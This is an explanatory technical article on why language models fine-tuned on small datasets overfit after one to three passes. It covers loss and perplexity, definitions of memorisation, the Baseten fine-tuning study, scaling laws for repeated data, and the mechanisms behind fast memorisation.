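# Why language models fine-tuned on small datasets overfit before they generalise

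## What do overfitting, memorisation and generalisation mean in fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to make it good at one task or one style of answer. When the dataset is small, the model tends to overfit, meaning that its predictions keep improving on the training examples while getting worse on unseen ones. With a few hundred or a few thousand examples, the worsening often starts after one to three passes through the data. The goal is generalisation, which is good performance on examples absent from the training data, but often the model first memorises, fitting particular training examples in a way that does not help with unseen ones.

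### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a given text. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes pretraining as making these predictions across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to give the tokens that actually came next a higher probability. Nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the correct next tokens. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) cites, for example, a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text.

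A pretrained model is good at continuing text but unreliable at following instructions. In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and instead produced an English sentence in which the dog crossed the road. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training on pairs of prompts and answers. The model still predicts the next token, as in pretraining, but each prompt now comes with an answer it should learn to reproduce, hence "supervised". Training typically makes several passes over a few thousand examples. A thousand examples with answers of 500 tokens each contain half a million answer tokens, about one thirty-millionth of the 15 trillion tokens mentioned above.

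Full fine-tuning updates all of the model's weights. LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes them and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix W, which becomes W + γBA, where A and B are thin matrices and γ is a fixed scaling constant. If W is 4,096 × 4,096 and the addition has rank 64 (B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows), A and B together contain about 3% as many numbers as W. The two methods perform similarly on small datasets. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared them on sets of 5,000 examples and found that LoRA achieved a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement in held-out loss, although full fine-tuning was at least as good in all 72 comparisons. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports equal performance on small and medium-sized datasets.

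### Loss, perplexity and accuracy

The quantity that fine-tuning pushes down is the loss. For a prompt *x* and a reference answer of *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_T, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the *t*-th token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, and the logarithm is natural. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the same expression as a sum without dividing by *T*. The division makes long and short answers comparable. Prompt tokens normally do not count towards the loss, since the model is being trained to answer prompts, not to write them.

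If a model gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8, 0.25 and 0.9, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 1.39 and 0.11, and their average, the loss, is 0.60. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 1.83. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is, on average, choosing between. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Neither measure has an upper limit. If only the third probability changed, from 0.25 to 0.001, the loss would rise to 1.98 and the perplexity to 7.3.

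Researchers measure accuracy by letting the model write its own answer and checking whether the final result is right. They compute loss by feeding the model the reference answer token by token, even where the model would have written something else. Loss therefore depends on how probable the model makes one particular wording, and it doesn't fall when the model favours a different correct answer. This means one measure can improve while the other gets worse.

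Neither measure means much on examples the model trained on. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual remedy, which is to divide the data into three non-overlapping parts. The training set is used to update the weights, and the validation set (they call it the development set) is used to make choices such as when to stop. The test set stays untouched until the end, because anyone who consults it after every change will gradually fit the model to it, even without training on it. Held-out loss is the loss on the validation or test set. A test example that slips into the training set gets an artificially high probability, and this contamination is hard to rule out with pretrained models. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, are on the web, so they may also be in the pretraining text.

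### Epochs, batches and updates

Training usually takes a batch of examples, computes the average loss on them and changes the weights once. Each change is called an update, or step. One complete run through the training set is called an epoch, or pass.

With batches of 16, a set of 1,000 examples gives 63 updates per epoch (62 full batches and one of eight), while a set of 50,000 gives 3,125. A training run of 3,125 updates can therefore use 50,000 different examples once each, or 1,000 examples about 50 times each. Both options take about the same amount of computation if the examples are of similar length, and only the number of unique examples differs. If an experiment on dataset size doesn't keep the number of updates fixed, its results are easy to misread, because one pass over a larger set also means more training.

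Batch size matters for the same reason. O'Neill and colleagues used batches of 8 to 64 on their sets of 5,000 examples, so one epoch took between 79 and 625 updates, and the smaller batches reached a lower loss. The amount of training in three epochs therefore depends on batch size and dataset size, and an epoch count from one experiment applies to another only if both are similar.

### Three different conditions

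*Vectorizing Classical Tamil* (2026) gives a clear example of overfitting in a small language model fine-tuned to write commentaries on classical Tamil verses. Over 20 epochs, the model's training loss fell from 5.78 to 1.86. Its held-out loss fell from 9.59 to a minimum of 9.42 at epoch 4, but by epoch 20 it was 9.79, higher than at the start. Overfitting began at epoch 4, and the researchers went back to the weights saved there. Even those weights were poor. If the losses are the usual per-token averages, 9.42 corresponds to a perplexity of about 12,000, so the model had learned almost nothing that carried over to new verses. Of five commentaries on held-out verses, four opened with the same phrase, and the five contained long stretches copied from unrelated training examples.

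Some authors use the word overfitting more narrowly. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it only for models whose test loss and test accuracy both get worse. It uses "over-memorization" for the state in which accuracy holds up even though test loss gets worse.

Memorisation has several competing definitions, as *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) notes, and the most prominent is exact reproduction. In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, Slack and Al Moubayed (2025) test for this by giving the fine-tuned model 12, 16 or 20 tokens from a training example and letting it continue with its most probable token at every step. They count the passage as memorised if the next 20 tokens match the original exactly.

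Morris and colleagues argue that a model can produce a string without having memorised it. If a training example pairs the question "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" with its 31-digit answer, a model that can do arithmetic will write those digits whether or not it has seen them before. They separate the information a model holds about one dataset, which they call unintended memorisation, from the information it holds about the process that produced the data, which is generalisation. They estimate unintended memorisation by comparing the trained model with a reference model that stands in for general knowledge of the subject. If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the trained model gives it 1 in 2, the trained model holds about nine bits about that passage in particular, because its probability is 500 times higher and 500 is roughly 2⁹. If the reference model's probability is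 just as high, the trained model holds none. Morris and colleagues applied this to models trained from scratch, but the calculation needs only a finished model and a reference, so it makes sense for fine-tuned models too. Its weak point is the reference model, since whatever that model fails to predict counts as memorised.

Overfitting and memorisation often occur together. According to *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), overfitting is sufficient for memorisation but not necessary, since large models have memorised passages in pretraining without any sign of overfitting. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023) therefore overstates the link when it describes memorisation as something that happens when a model overfits.

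Failure to generalise means poor performance on new cases, whatever the cause. Memorisation is one cause. *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* recounts that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, struggled when researchers slightly changed programming exercises from the website HackerRank, and tended to give the solution to the original exercise. But a model can also fail because it has learned too little. Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo3-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion weights, for one epoch on 51,200 worked solutions and other long answers. The model had not memorised its training set, since its top choice for the next token was right for only 75.7% of the tokens in a sample of its training answers. It also did badly on new problems, solving an average of 17.2% across two sets of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science.

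In the opposite case from the same experiment, Olmo3-7B trained for 64 epochs on 800 examples, with the same number of updates, and predicted 100% of the sampled training tokens correctly. By that measure it had memorised its training set, but it also solved 38.9% of the new problems, its best result at that number of updates. Full memorisation does not guarantee good results on new problems, though. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also reached 100%, and its score then fell with further repetition, from 22.9% at 32 epochs to 12.4% at 128. Because the number of updates was fixed, more epochs also meant fewer unique examples (400 at 128 epochs), which may have contributed to the decline.

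A model can memorise and generalise at the same time, and the two may share parts of the network. *Reason to Rote* (2025) traced which components of a language model were active when it reproduced memorised wrong answers and which were active when it solved new problems correctly. The components active on new problems appeared to be a subset of those active on memorised answers. If this holds more widely, memorisation builds on the components used for generalisation rather than replacing them.

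### New examples and new tasks

A fine-tuned model that does well on unseen examples of its own task may still have become worse at other tasks. Ruan and colleagues found a mild form of this when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems with LoRA and compared the model after 3 epochs with the model after 10. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems close to the training data, its score rose from 75.6% to 76.4%. On six other mathematics and science tests, with questions less like the training data, its average fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. The size of this effect is uncertain, because nearly half of the drop comes from a single test and the score on one of the others rose. O'Neill and colleagues measured whether fine-tuned models still followed general instructions. Past about two epochs that ability eroded, while the models did not get better at their own task.

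Deciding what counts as a new task takes some care. Super Natural Instructions, a large collection of fine-tuning data, covers about 1,600 tasks, but 25 of them are versions of the same task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Training a model on 24 of these versions and testing it on the other does not test it on a new task. Jurafsky and Martin describe the standard solution, which is to group tasks by similarity and withhold a whole group from training.

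Models fine-tuned on small datasets also memorise early. Slack and Al Moubayed fine-tuned models of 1.4 billion to 70 billion weights on at most 5,000 examples for up to eight epochs, and after every epoch they counted the passages that the model could recite. The count rose sharply in the first few epochs, often well before the held-out perplexity or the task score was at its best. The models fitted the small set almost at once, often before they had learned what the examples have in common. This is puzzling, because a pretrained model already has the grammar and vocabulary, and often much of the subject matter, so one might expect it to need the examples only to learn what the task requires.

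## How soon does overfitting start, and how does dataset size move it?

Overfitting usually starts after one to three passes through datasets of a few hundred to 15,000 examples, at least in models with several billion weights. Adding examples lowers the minimum held-out loss, but in the main experiment on this question, the minimum still came after about the same number of passes. Formulas fitted to pretraining runs predict instead that the minimum should come after more passes when there is more unique data, and after fewer when the model is larger.

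### Two passes over 5,000 examples

The most systematic evidence comes from a September 2026 study by O'Neill and colleagues at the company Baseten. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two open models with 8 billion weights each, on four tasks from Baseten's customers, with 5,000 examples per task. They used both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and trained for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs.

Each of these was a separate run with its own learning-rate schedule. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rose briefly at the start of a run and then decayed until the end. An eight-epoch run therefore still had a high learning rate after two epochs, when a two-epoch run had finished its decay.

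In every combination of model, method and task, held-out loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose through epoch eight. On the harder tasks it rose by 40 to 120%. For example, a 120% rise takes a loss of 0.40 to 0.88, and perplexity from 1.5 to 2.4. The untuned models' loss was several times higher than the best fine-tuned loss.

Answer quality did not follow the loss. O'Neill and colleagues had a language model grade the outputs against criteria agreed with each customer, and the grades held steady or rose through eight epochs. On three of the four tasks, the longest-trained models scored 0.32 to 0.66 higher on a 0-to-1 scale than the untuned models. On the fourth, leasing, they gained little because the untuned models already did well.

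These grades need some care because a model drafted the training answers and revised them until they passed the same evaluation that later graded the fine-tuned models. A model that closely imitates its training answers will therefore tend to score well. The data also contains few errors or contradictions, so memorising it probably does less harm than memorising ordinary data. Still, the result fits Kopiczko and colleagues' finding that, with long worked solutions, accuracy kept improving until the model predicted its training answers almost perfectly.

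Extra epochs most clearly harmed general instruction-following, which O'Neill and colleagues measured with IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Qwen3-8B scored 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on the customer-support task and 0.34 after eight. Scores fell with more epochs in about half of the combinations, most steeply on tasks with many instructions. On tasks that mainly extract information, scores were already low and stayed flat. Using LoRA did not prevent the decline. Training on one task also lowered the grades on the other three by 0.05 to 0.44 compared with the untuned model.

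Some of the damage in long runs may come from large updates late in training rather than from repetition. In a single extra run, O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight epochs without letting the learning rate decay. The held-out loss was almost the same as with decay (0.13 against 0.14), but the IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39.

### Tripling the dataset

O'Neill and colleagues then trained the two 8B models with LoRA on 10,000 and 15,000 examples, for 1, 2 and 4 epochs, on three of the tasks. Fresh examples lowered the loss in every comparison. In 12 of the comparisons, both runs processed the same total number of examples, such as 5,000 examples twice against 10,000 once, and the larger set gave a loss 16% lower on average.

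Another 18 comparisons, between 10,000 and 15,000 examples, showed an average reduction of 5.9%. The paper also calls these matched, but the total number of examples processed cannot be equal, because the runs on 10,000 examples process 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 and those on 15,000 process 15,000, 30,000 or 60,000. The comparisons probably match the number of epochs instead, which gives the runs on the larger set 50% more updates. This makes them weaker evidence that fresh data helps than the first 12.

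The best number of epochs hardly changed with dataset size. On the larger datasets, four epochs always gave a higher loss than the better of one and two. In five of the six combinations of model and task, the lowest loss overall came from training for two epochs on 15,000 examples. IFEval scores were lower after four epochs than after one in 10 of 12 cases, by 0.15 on average, although each score is based on only 50 prompts.

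O'Neill and colleagues used a batch size of 8 for the leasing task, so an epoch takes 625 updates with 5,000 examples and 1,875 with 15,000. Overfitting began after about two epochs with either set, which is near 1,250 updates for the smaller and 3,750 for the larger. Measured in updates, the onset was therefore roughly proportional to dataset size. A limit of 1,250 updates, chosen from the small set, would end training on the large one two thirds of the way through its first epoch.

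"Near two" is a rough figure, however, because the runs lasted 1, 2 and 4 epochs. The best number of epochs could be between about 1.4 and 2.8 and still show up as 2, so it might have grown by half, or even nearly doubled, without any visible change in the results.

### Smaller and larger datasets

Malíčková (2026), in *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models*, used LoRA and 1,458 conversation pairs to teach models to reply with short, probing questions. The eighteen runs combined three LoRA ranks with six training lengths from 1 to 10 epochs. The lowest held-out loss was about 0.92, after two to three epochs. In a ten-epoch run at rank 32, held-out loss rose from 1.04 after three epochs to 1.21 after five and 1.41 after ten, while training loss fell to 0.05. A two-epoch run at the same rank finished at 0.92. The difference between 0.92 and 1.04 probably reflects the schedule, because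 the longer run was still making large updates after three epochs.

Baral, Khanal and colleagues (2026) studied an even smaller case in *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on solutions that DeepSeek-R1, a larger model, had written to problems from a mathematics competition at Northern Kentucky University. Training a smaller model on a larger one's output is called distillation.

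| Updates | Training loss | Held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not reported | 0.928 |
| 200 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
| 400 | 0.054 | 0.555 |
| 600 | 0.014 | 0.616 |
| 800 | 0.013 | 0.787 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.826 |

Baral and colleagues had 594 solutions they had checked but set aside the problems from the last four of 15 years, which leaves roughly 440 for training. With batches of four, 200 updates cover 800 examples, or a little under two passes. The listed checkpoints are 200 updates apart, so the true minimum could lie well before or after update 200. Accuracy was 69.4% after 200 updates and 67.6% after 1,000, but both figures cover 651 problems that apparently include the training problems.

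At the other extreme, in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion weights on three collections of about 300 million tokens each, one of chemistry text, one of music notation and one of mathematical proofs. Held-out loss began to rise after roughly five epochs. By comparison, the answers in O'Neill and colleagues' largest set, which has 5,000 examples, total about 15 million tokens.

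| Study | Unique data | Batch size | Passes at lowest held-out loss | Updates at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baral and colleagues | about 440 examples | 4 | just under 2 | 200 |
| Malíčková | 1,458 examples | 4 | 2 to 3 | 730 to 1,100 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 5,000 examples | 8 | about 2 | 1,250 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 15,000 examples | 8 | about 2 | 3,750 |
| Baek and colleagues | 300 million tokens | not comparable | about 5 | not comparable |

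These results are weak evidence for a general rule. The studies differ in model, task, learning rate and method, so comparing rows of the table does not isolate the effect of dataset size. Only O'Neill and colleagues varied both size and epochs, and their largest dataset was just three times the size of their smallest. The curve from Baral and colleagues comes from a single run. Some of Malíčková's figures conflict. The introduction gives a loss of 0.919 for a model with 14 billion weights, while the results table gives 0.346. Malíčková also trained on subsets of 146 to 1,458 pairs, but always for five epochs, so those runs cannot show whether the minimum moved.

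### Laws for repeated data in pretraining

Researchers have mapped the effects of repetition in much more detail for pretraining. They summarise the results as scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict loss from quantities such as model size and amount of data. The usual starting point is the Chinchilla law of 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

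*L* is the held-out loss, *N* the number of weights in the model and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is a loss that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. *A*, *B*, α and β are positive constants that researchers fit to the runs.

The Chinchilla law assumes that the model sees every token once. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues adapted it to repeated data by replacing *D* with an effective amount of data. With *U* for the number of unique tokens and *k* for the number of passes, it is

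$$\hat{D} = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - \exp\left(-\frac{k-1}{R^{*}}\right)\right)\right]$$

The constant *R*\* controls how quickly repetition loses its value. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted this formula to their own runs and got an *R*\* of about 7.8. At that value, four passes are equivalent to about 3.5 passes over fresh data, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 8.8. Muennighoff and colleagues applied a similar discount to weights beyond what the unique data can support. Their law captures diminishing returns but cannot describe overfitting, because every extra pass adds to the effective data and so the predicted loss never rises.

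Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, proposed a formula in which the effective data can shrink:

$$\hat{D} = U\,k^{p}\exp\left(-\left(\frac{k-1}{k_0}\right)^{s}\right), \qquad k_0 = c\,\frac{U^{m}}{N^{q}}$$

The factor *k* to the power *p* represents what the model learns from repetition, and the exponential represents overfitting. The quantity *k*₀ sets how many passes it takes for overfitting to win, and *s* sets how sharply it takes over. From more than 20,000 runs, Ni and colleagues estimated *m* at 0.39 and *q* at 0.55 (the other constants are *p* = 1.49, *s* = 0.40 and *c* = 254). The best number of passes therefore grows roughly as

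$$k_{\text{best}} \propto \frac{U^{0.39}}{N^{0.55}}$$

The number of passes before overfitting starts grows by a factor of about 2.5 with ten times more unique data and shrinks by a factor of about 3.5 with a model ten times larger. For a model with 10 billion weights, the law predicts that overfitting starts at 11 passes over 10 million tokens and at 29 passes over 100 million.

Ni and colleagues trained diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text. These models can use many more repetitions of the same data than models that predict the next token, so the paper's absolute numbers do not apply to ordinary language models. Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their formula has no strict theoretical justification and tends to overestimate the best number of epochs.

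Lovelace and colleagues worked with ordinary language models. They trained hundreds of them from scratch, with 15 million to 1 billion weights, on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. Their law counts repeated tokens as if they were fresh and then adds a separate penalty for repetition:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(Uk)^{\beta}} + P\,(k-1)\,\frac{N}{U}$$

*P* is the only new constant, fitted at 0.023. The penalty is zero on the first pass, grows with every repeat, and is larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. This version explained 95% of the variation in loss among runs with repeated data, against 58% for the 2023 law. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the 2023 law predicted that a model with 950 million weights trained for seven epochs would do best, and that model reached a perplexity of 19.3. The most detailed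 version of the new law predicted 2.2 billion weights and three epochs, which reached a lower perplexity of 17.7.

The onset follows from the formula. Held-out loss is lowest where the gain from one more pass equals the added penalty. Setting the derivative with respect to *k* to zero gives

$$k_{\text{best}} = \left(\frac{\beta B\,U^{1-\beta}}{P N}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta}}$$

With the fitted β of 0.43, the best number of passes grows as *U* to the power 0.40 and shrinks as *N* to the power 0.70. A model with 250 million weights and 200 million unique tokens should start to overfit after about eight passes. In the most detailed version the penalty has the form

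$$P\,(k-1)^{\delta}\,\frac{N^{\kappa}}{U^{\lambda}}$$

with δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and λ = 0.85. The same calculation then gives exponents of about 0.20 for data and 0.64 for model size. All of these estimates agree on the directions, but the effect of data is uncertain by a factor of two in the exponent.

Baek and colleagues fitted another formula, for a small specialised dataset mixed into general pretraining text. They treat held-out loss as the training loss plus the gap between the two. Both the training loss and the gap follow power laws in the number of tokens processed. Overfitting starts when the gap grows faster than the training loss falls.

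The effect of dataset size has some theoretical support. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) analyses linear regression, a far simpler model than a language model, and shows that the benefit of repetition levels off later when the dataset is larger. The proof assumes a constant learning rate and does not cover neural networks.

### A law for fine-tuning

Few fine-tuning laws include both dataset size and repetition. A 2024 law by Zhang and colleagues relates fine-tuning loss to model size and number of examples but leaves out epochs. The closest match comes from Fu and Zhan's *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval* (November 2026). They fine-tuned five pretrained models from the BERT family, an older type of language model that analyses text but does not write it, to match search queries with relevant passages. The training sets ranged from 5,000 to 320,000 pairs, and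 every run continued past its lowest held-out loss.

Fu and Zhan found that the number of updates needed to reach the minimum, *S*, follows

$$S \propto \frac{1}{\eta}\,\frac{U^{0.92}}{N^{0.51}}$$

where η is the learning rate and *U* now counts unique examples. The number of passes is *S* times the batch size divided by *U*, so it changes as *U* to the power −0.08. It is almost constant. Going from 5,000 to 320,000 examples multiplies the data by 64 and reduces the best number of passes by roughly a quarter. The minimum loss itself falls steadily, by about 13% each time the data doubles.

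This is the same pattern that O'Neill and colleagues found, over a much wider range of sizes. But the number of passes is very different. One of the BERT models reached its minimum after 4,000 updates on 40,000 pairs, which is about 100 passes at a batch size of 1,024. These models are tiny by current standards, with at most 110 million weights, and Fu and Zhan used very low learning rates. The training objective differs too. The model learns to rank the right passage above 256 randomly drawn wrong ones, so if the draw changes from pass to pass, a repeated query is not quite the same example.

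### Testing the pretraining laws on fine-tuning

The absolute predictions of the pretraining laws fail badly. O'Neill and colleagues' set of 15,000 documentation examples contains about 45 million answer tokens. For a model with 8 billion weights, the simple penalty of Lovelace and colleagues would add about 4 to the loss on the second pass, so one pass would be best. The measured losses were below 1, and two passes beat one in most cases. This is hardly a fair test of the formula, because the models in the repeated-data runs used to fit it had at most about five weights per unique token, and here there are almost 180.

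The predicted trends are a better test. With data exponents of 0.20 to 0.40, tripling the dataset should multiply the best number of epochs by 1.25 to 1.55. O'Neill and colleagues could easily have missed a change of that size, since they tested only 1, 2 and 4 epochs. Their follow-up therefore shows the effect is small but does not contradict the laws.

Two other comparisons are harder to reconcile with the pretraining exponents. The four tasks in the Baseten study have 5,000 examples each, but their answer tokens differ by a factor of about 20. An exponent of 0.39 would give the task with the longest answers about three times as many useful passes as the one with the shortest, yet all four tasks reached the minimum by about two epochs. Across Fu and Zhan's 64-fold range, the exponents predict two to five times as many useful passes, but the number fell slightly.

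The evidence on model size is mixed. Fu and Zhan's larger models reached their minimum loss in fewer updates, as the pretraining laws predict. By contrast, when O'Neill and colleagues added Qwen3-1.7B, its held-out loss rose more steeply after its minimum than that of the 8B models, although Lovelace and colleagues' penalty implies that the smaller model should have overfitted less. This result comes from one small model and concerns how fast the loss rose, not when it began to rise.

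On Qwen3-8B, LoRA trains about 5% as many weights as full fine-tuning does. If *N* meant the number of weights being trained, LoRA should have allowed five to eight times more passes before overfitting, but both methods overfitted after about two. The size of the pretrained model may still matter, but the number of weights that fine-tuning adjusts seems to matter little at this scale.

### What could explain the difference

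Overfitting starts after so few passes partly because fine-tuning data usually isn't mixed with other text. Baek and colleagues tested the same music data in pretraining and in fine-tuning. When it made up 10% of the pretraining text, held-out loss on music began to rise after 50 to 70 billion tokens in total, when the model had seen the music data about 17 to 23 times. When they fine-tuned on the music data alone, the loss began to rise after about five passes. They attribute the difference to the general text, which keeps the model from fitting the specialised data too closely.

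The learning rate also affects when overfitting starts. Fu and Zhan found that halving it roughly doubled the number of updates before the minimum and left the minimum loss almost unchanged. O'Neill and colleagues chose their learning rates in one-epoch runs on 5,000 examples and kept them for the longer runs. A rate that works best for one epoch is probably too high for eight, so their figure of two epochs may be partly due to this choice. A lower rate might have moved it to three or four. The learning rate cannot explain why more data made so little difference, though, because it was the same for every dataset size.

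In the additive law, more unique data reduces both the benefit of another pass and the penalty for it. In pretraining the penalty shrinks faster, so larger datasets tolerate more repetition. If fine-tuning overfits after the same number of passes regardless of dataset size, the benefit and the penalty would have to shrink at about the same rate. One plausible reason is that a model with billions of weights has so much spare capacity that tripling the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples does little to slow the memorisation of each one.

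A similar argument may explain the result for the 1.7B model. A larger model trained from scratch has more capacity to memorise and no pretraining to build on. A larger pretrained model usually predicts the new data better from the start of fine-tuning and needs to change less. Baek and colleagues saw this benefit among models of equal size, where those that had met the specialised data in pretraining began fine-tuning with a lower loss and overfitted less. For Qwen3-8B, a better starting point may have outweighed the greater capacity to memorise. Nobody has yet tested this by fine-tuning a full range of model sizes on several dataset sizes with closely spaced checkpoints.

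## Why can a large model memorise a small dataset in a few passes?

Training on an example once can make its answer noticeably more probable, and the effect often lasts until the model sees the example again. The strength of the effect depends on pretraining, model size and learning rate. Capacity is rarely the limit, because a thousand typical answers fill less than 1% of what an ordinary LoRA adapter can hold.

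### Steps in the training curve

Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss dropped abruptly from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first epoch and from 0.5 to below 0.2 after the second, but hardly moved during the second and third epochs. A loss of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 45% for the correct answer, 0.5 to 61% and 0.2 to 82%. They suspected a bug in the training software, but other developers had seen the same pattern with their own code, and with full fine-tuning as well as LoRA.

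In the first epoch, each batch's loss is measured before the model has trained on that batch, so the training loss is in effect a held-out loss. The last batch of the first epoch and the first batch of the second are only one update apart, which is far too little training to make the model much better at science questions in general. But the model has already trained once on the second epoch's examples, up to a whole epoch earlier, so the effect of that training must have survived many updates on other examples.

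Whitaker fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming instructions as a control in a companion report, Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*. The steps in the loss curve appeared with three epochs on 5,000 examples, but not with one epoch on 15,000 examples, which took the same number of updates.

Howard and Whitaker also varied the learning rate within each epoch. It rose over the first 10% of the batches and then decayed, and the second epoch repeated both the schedule and the order of the batches. If a model memorises a batch better when the learning rate is high, the loss in the second epoch should start high, fall for the batches seen near the peak and rise again for the last ones, which is what happened. The rise in training loss is hard to explain as ordinary learning, but it makes sense if the model had memorised the last batches less well.

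Reshuffling the data between epochs can also contribute to these steps. Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, trained small BERT models from scratch and saw the loss drop sharply at the start of each epoch and then climb gradually. They attribute this pattern to reshuffling and to Adam, a widely used rule for turning gradients into weight changes. With reshuffling, some examples fall near the end of one epoch and the start of the next, so they repeat almost immediately. The pattern nearly vanished when the order stayed the same. Reshuffling may therefore exaggerate the steps in ordinary runs, but it cannot explain the result of Howard and Whitaker's test, which used a fixed order.

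*Reawakening knowledge* (2024) reports that when documents repeat in the same order, a fine-tuned Pythia-1B model's loss on a document starts to fall before the document returns. Some of the low loss in the fixed-order test may therefore come from training on the preceding batches, although that effect also depends on what the model retained from the first pass.

Later fine-tuning studies treat the steps as normal, and *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) calls them characteristic. In that paper's training run, the held-out loss flattened at 0.47 without rising, while the training loss fell to 0.29. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025), the held-out loss rose alongside similar steps. A step is therefore evidence of memorisation, but it does not prove that overfitting has begun.

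A model can rarely reproduce an example word for word after seeing it once. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted new 256-token passages into a single batch while continuing the pretraining of Pythia models. With a batch size of 128, the model with 6.9 billion weights later reproduced at most about 12 tokens of a passage on average, and fewer with larger batches.

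In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) found the same in fine-tuning. They trained Pythia-1.4B for one epoch on a million short passages and prompted it with the first 50 tokens of each. It reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly for only 0.015% of web passages and 4.6% of emails, not counting those it could complete before fine-tuning. The memorised passages usually shared more phrases with the rest of the fine-tuning data than comparable passages did, so the model had often seen parts of them more than once.

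### Features from pretraining

The effect of one update can be written down approximately. If the model takes a plain gradient step on example *x* with learning rate η, the loss on another example *x*′ changes by

$$\Delta L(x') \approx -\eta\, g(x)\cdot g(x')$$

where *g* is the gradient, a list of how strongly the loss responds to each weight. For *x* itself the product is the squared length of *g*(*x*), so its loss falls. If the gradients of other examples point in a similar direction, their loss falls too and the model has learned something general. If they are nearly perpendicular, the update has helped only *x*, which is memorisation.

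A pretrained model already has features, internal signals that respond to particular subjects, phrasings and structures. Different examples activate different combinations of them, so a small change to the weights can raise the probability of one answer with little effect on the others. A model trained from scratch has to develop these features first. Howard and Whitaker similarly suggest that fine-tuning mostly draws on abilities the model already has. They also suggest that the loss falls smoothly in a consistent direction, which lets the Adam optimiser take large steps.

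An older result shows how small the necessary changes can be. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained only a short list of *d* numbers, *z*, and used a fixed random projection *P* to spread them over all the weights:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(z)$$

The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of trainable parameters that achieves 90% of full fine-tuning's score. RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, but it needed only 207 trainable parameters to reach that threshold when judging whether two sentences mean the same, a task with about 3,700 training pairs. The intrinsic dimension fell as pretraining went on, and it was generally lower in larger models.

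Intrinsic dimension measures how easily a model learns a task, not how easily it memorises examples. At about four bits per weight, the highest storage rate measured in language models, 207 numbers could hold only about 830 bits. That is too few to store even the yes-or-no labels of 3,700 pairs, so most of what the numbers encoded must have been general patterns.

Huang and colleagues took versions of the same model saved after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps of pretraining and trained each on the same new passages equally often. The later versions memorised longer stretches. In most cases, passages of real text were also easier to memorise than the same tokens in random order. *FictionalQA* (2025) similarly attributes the quick memorisation of invented documents in fine-tuning to their plausible style.

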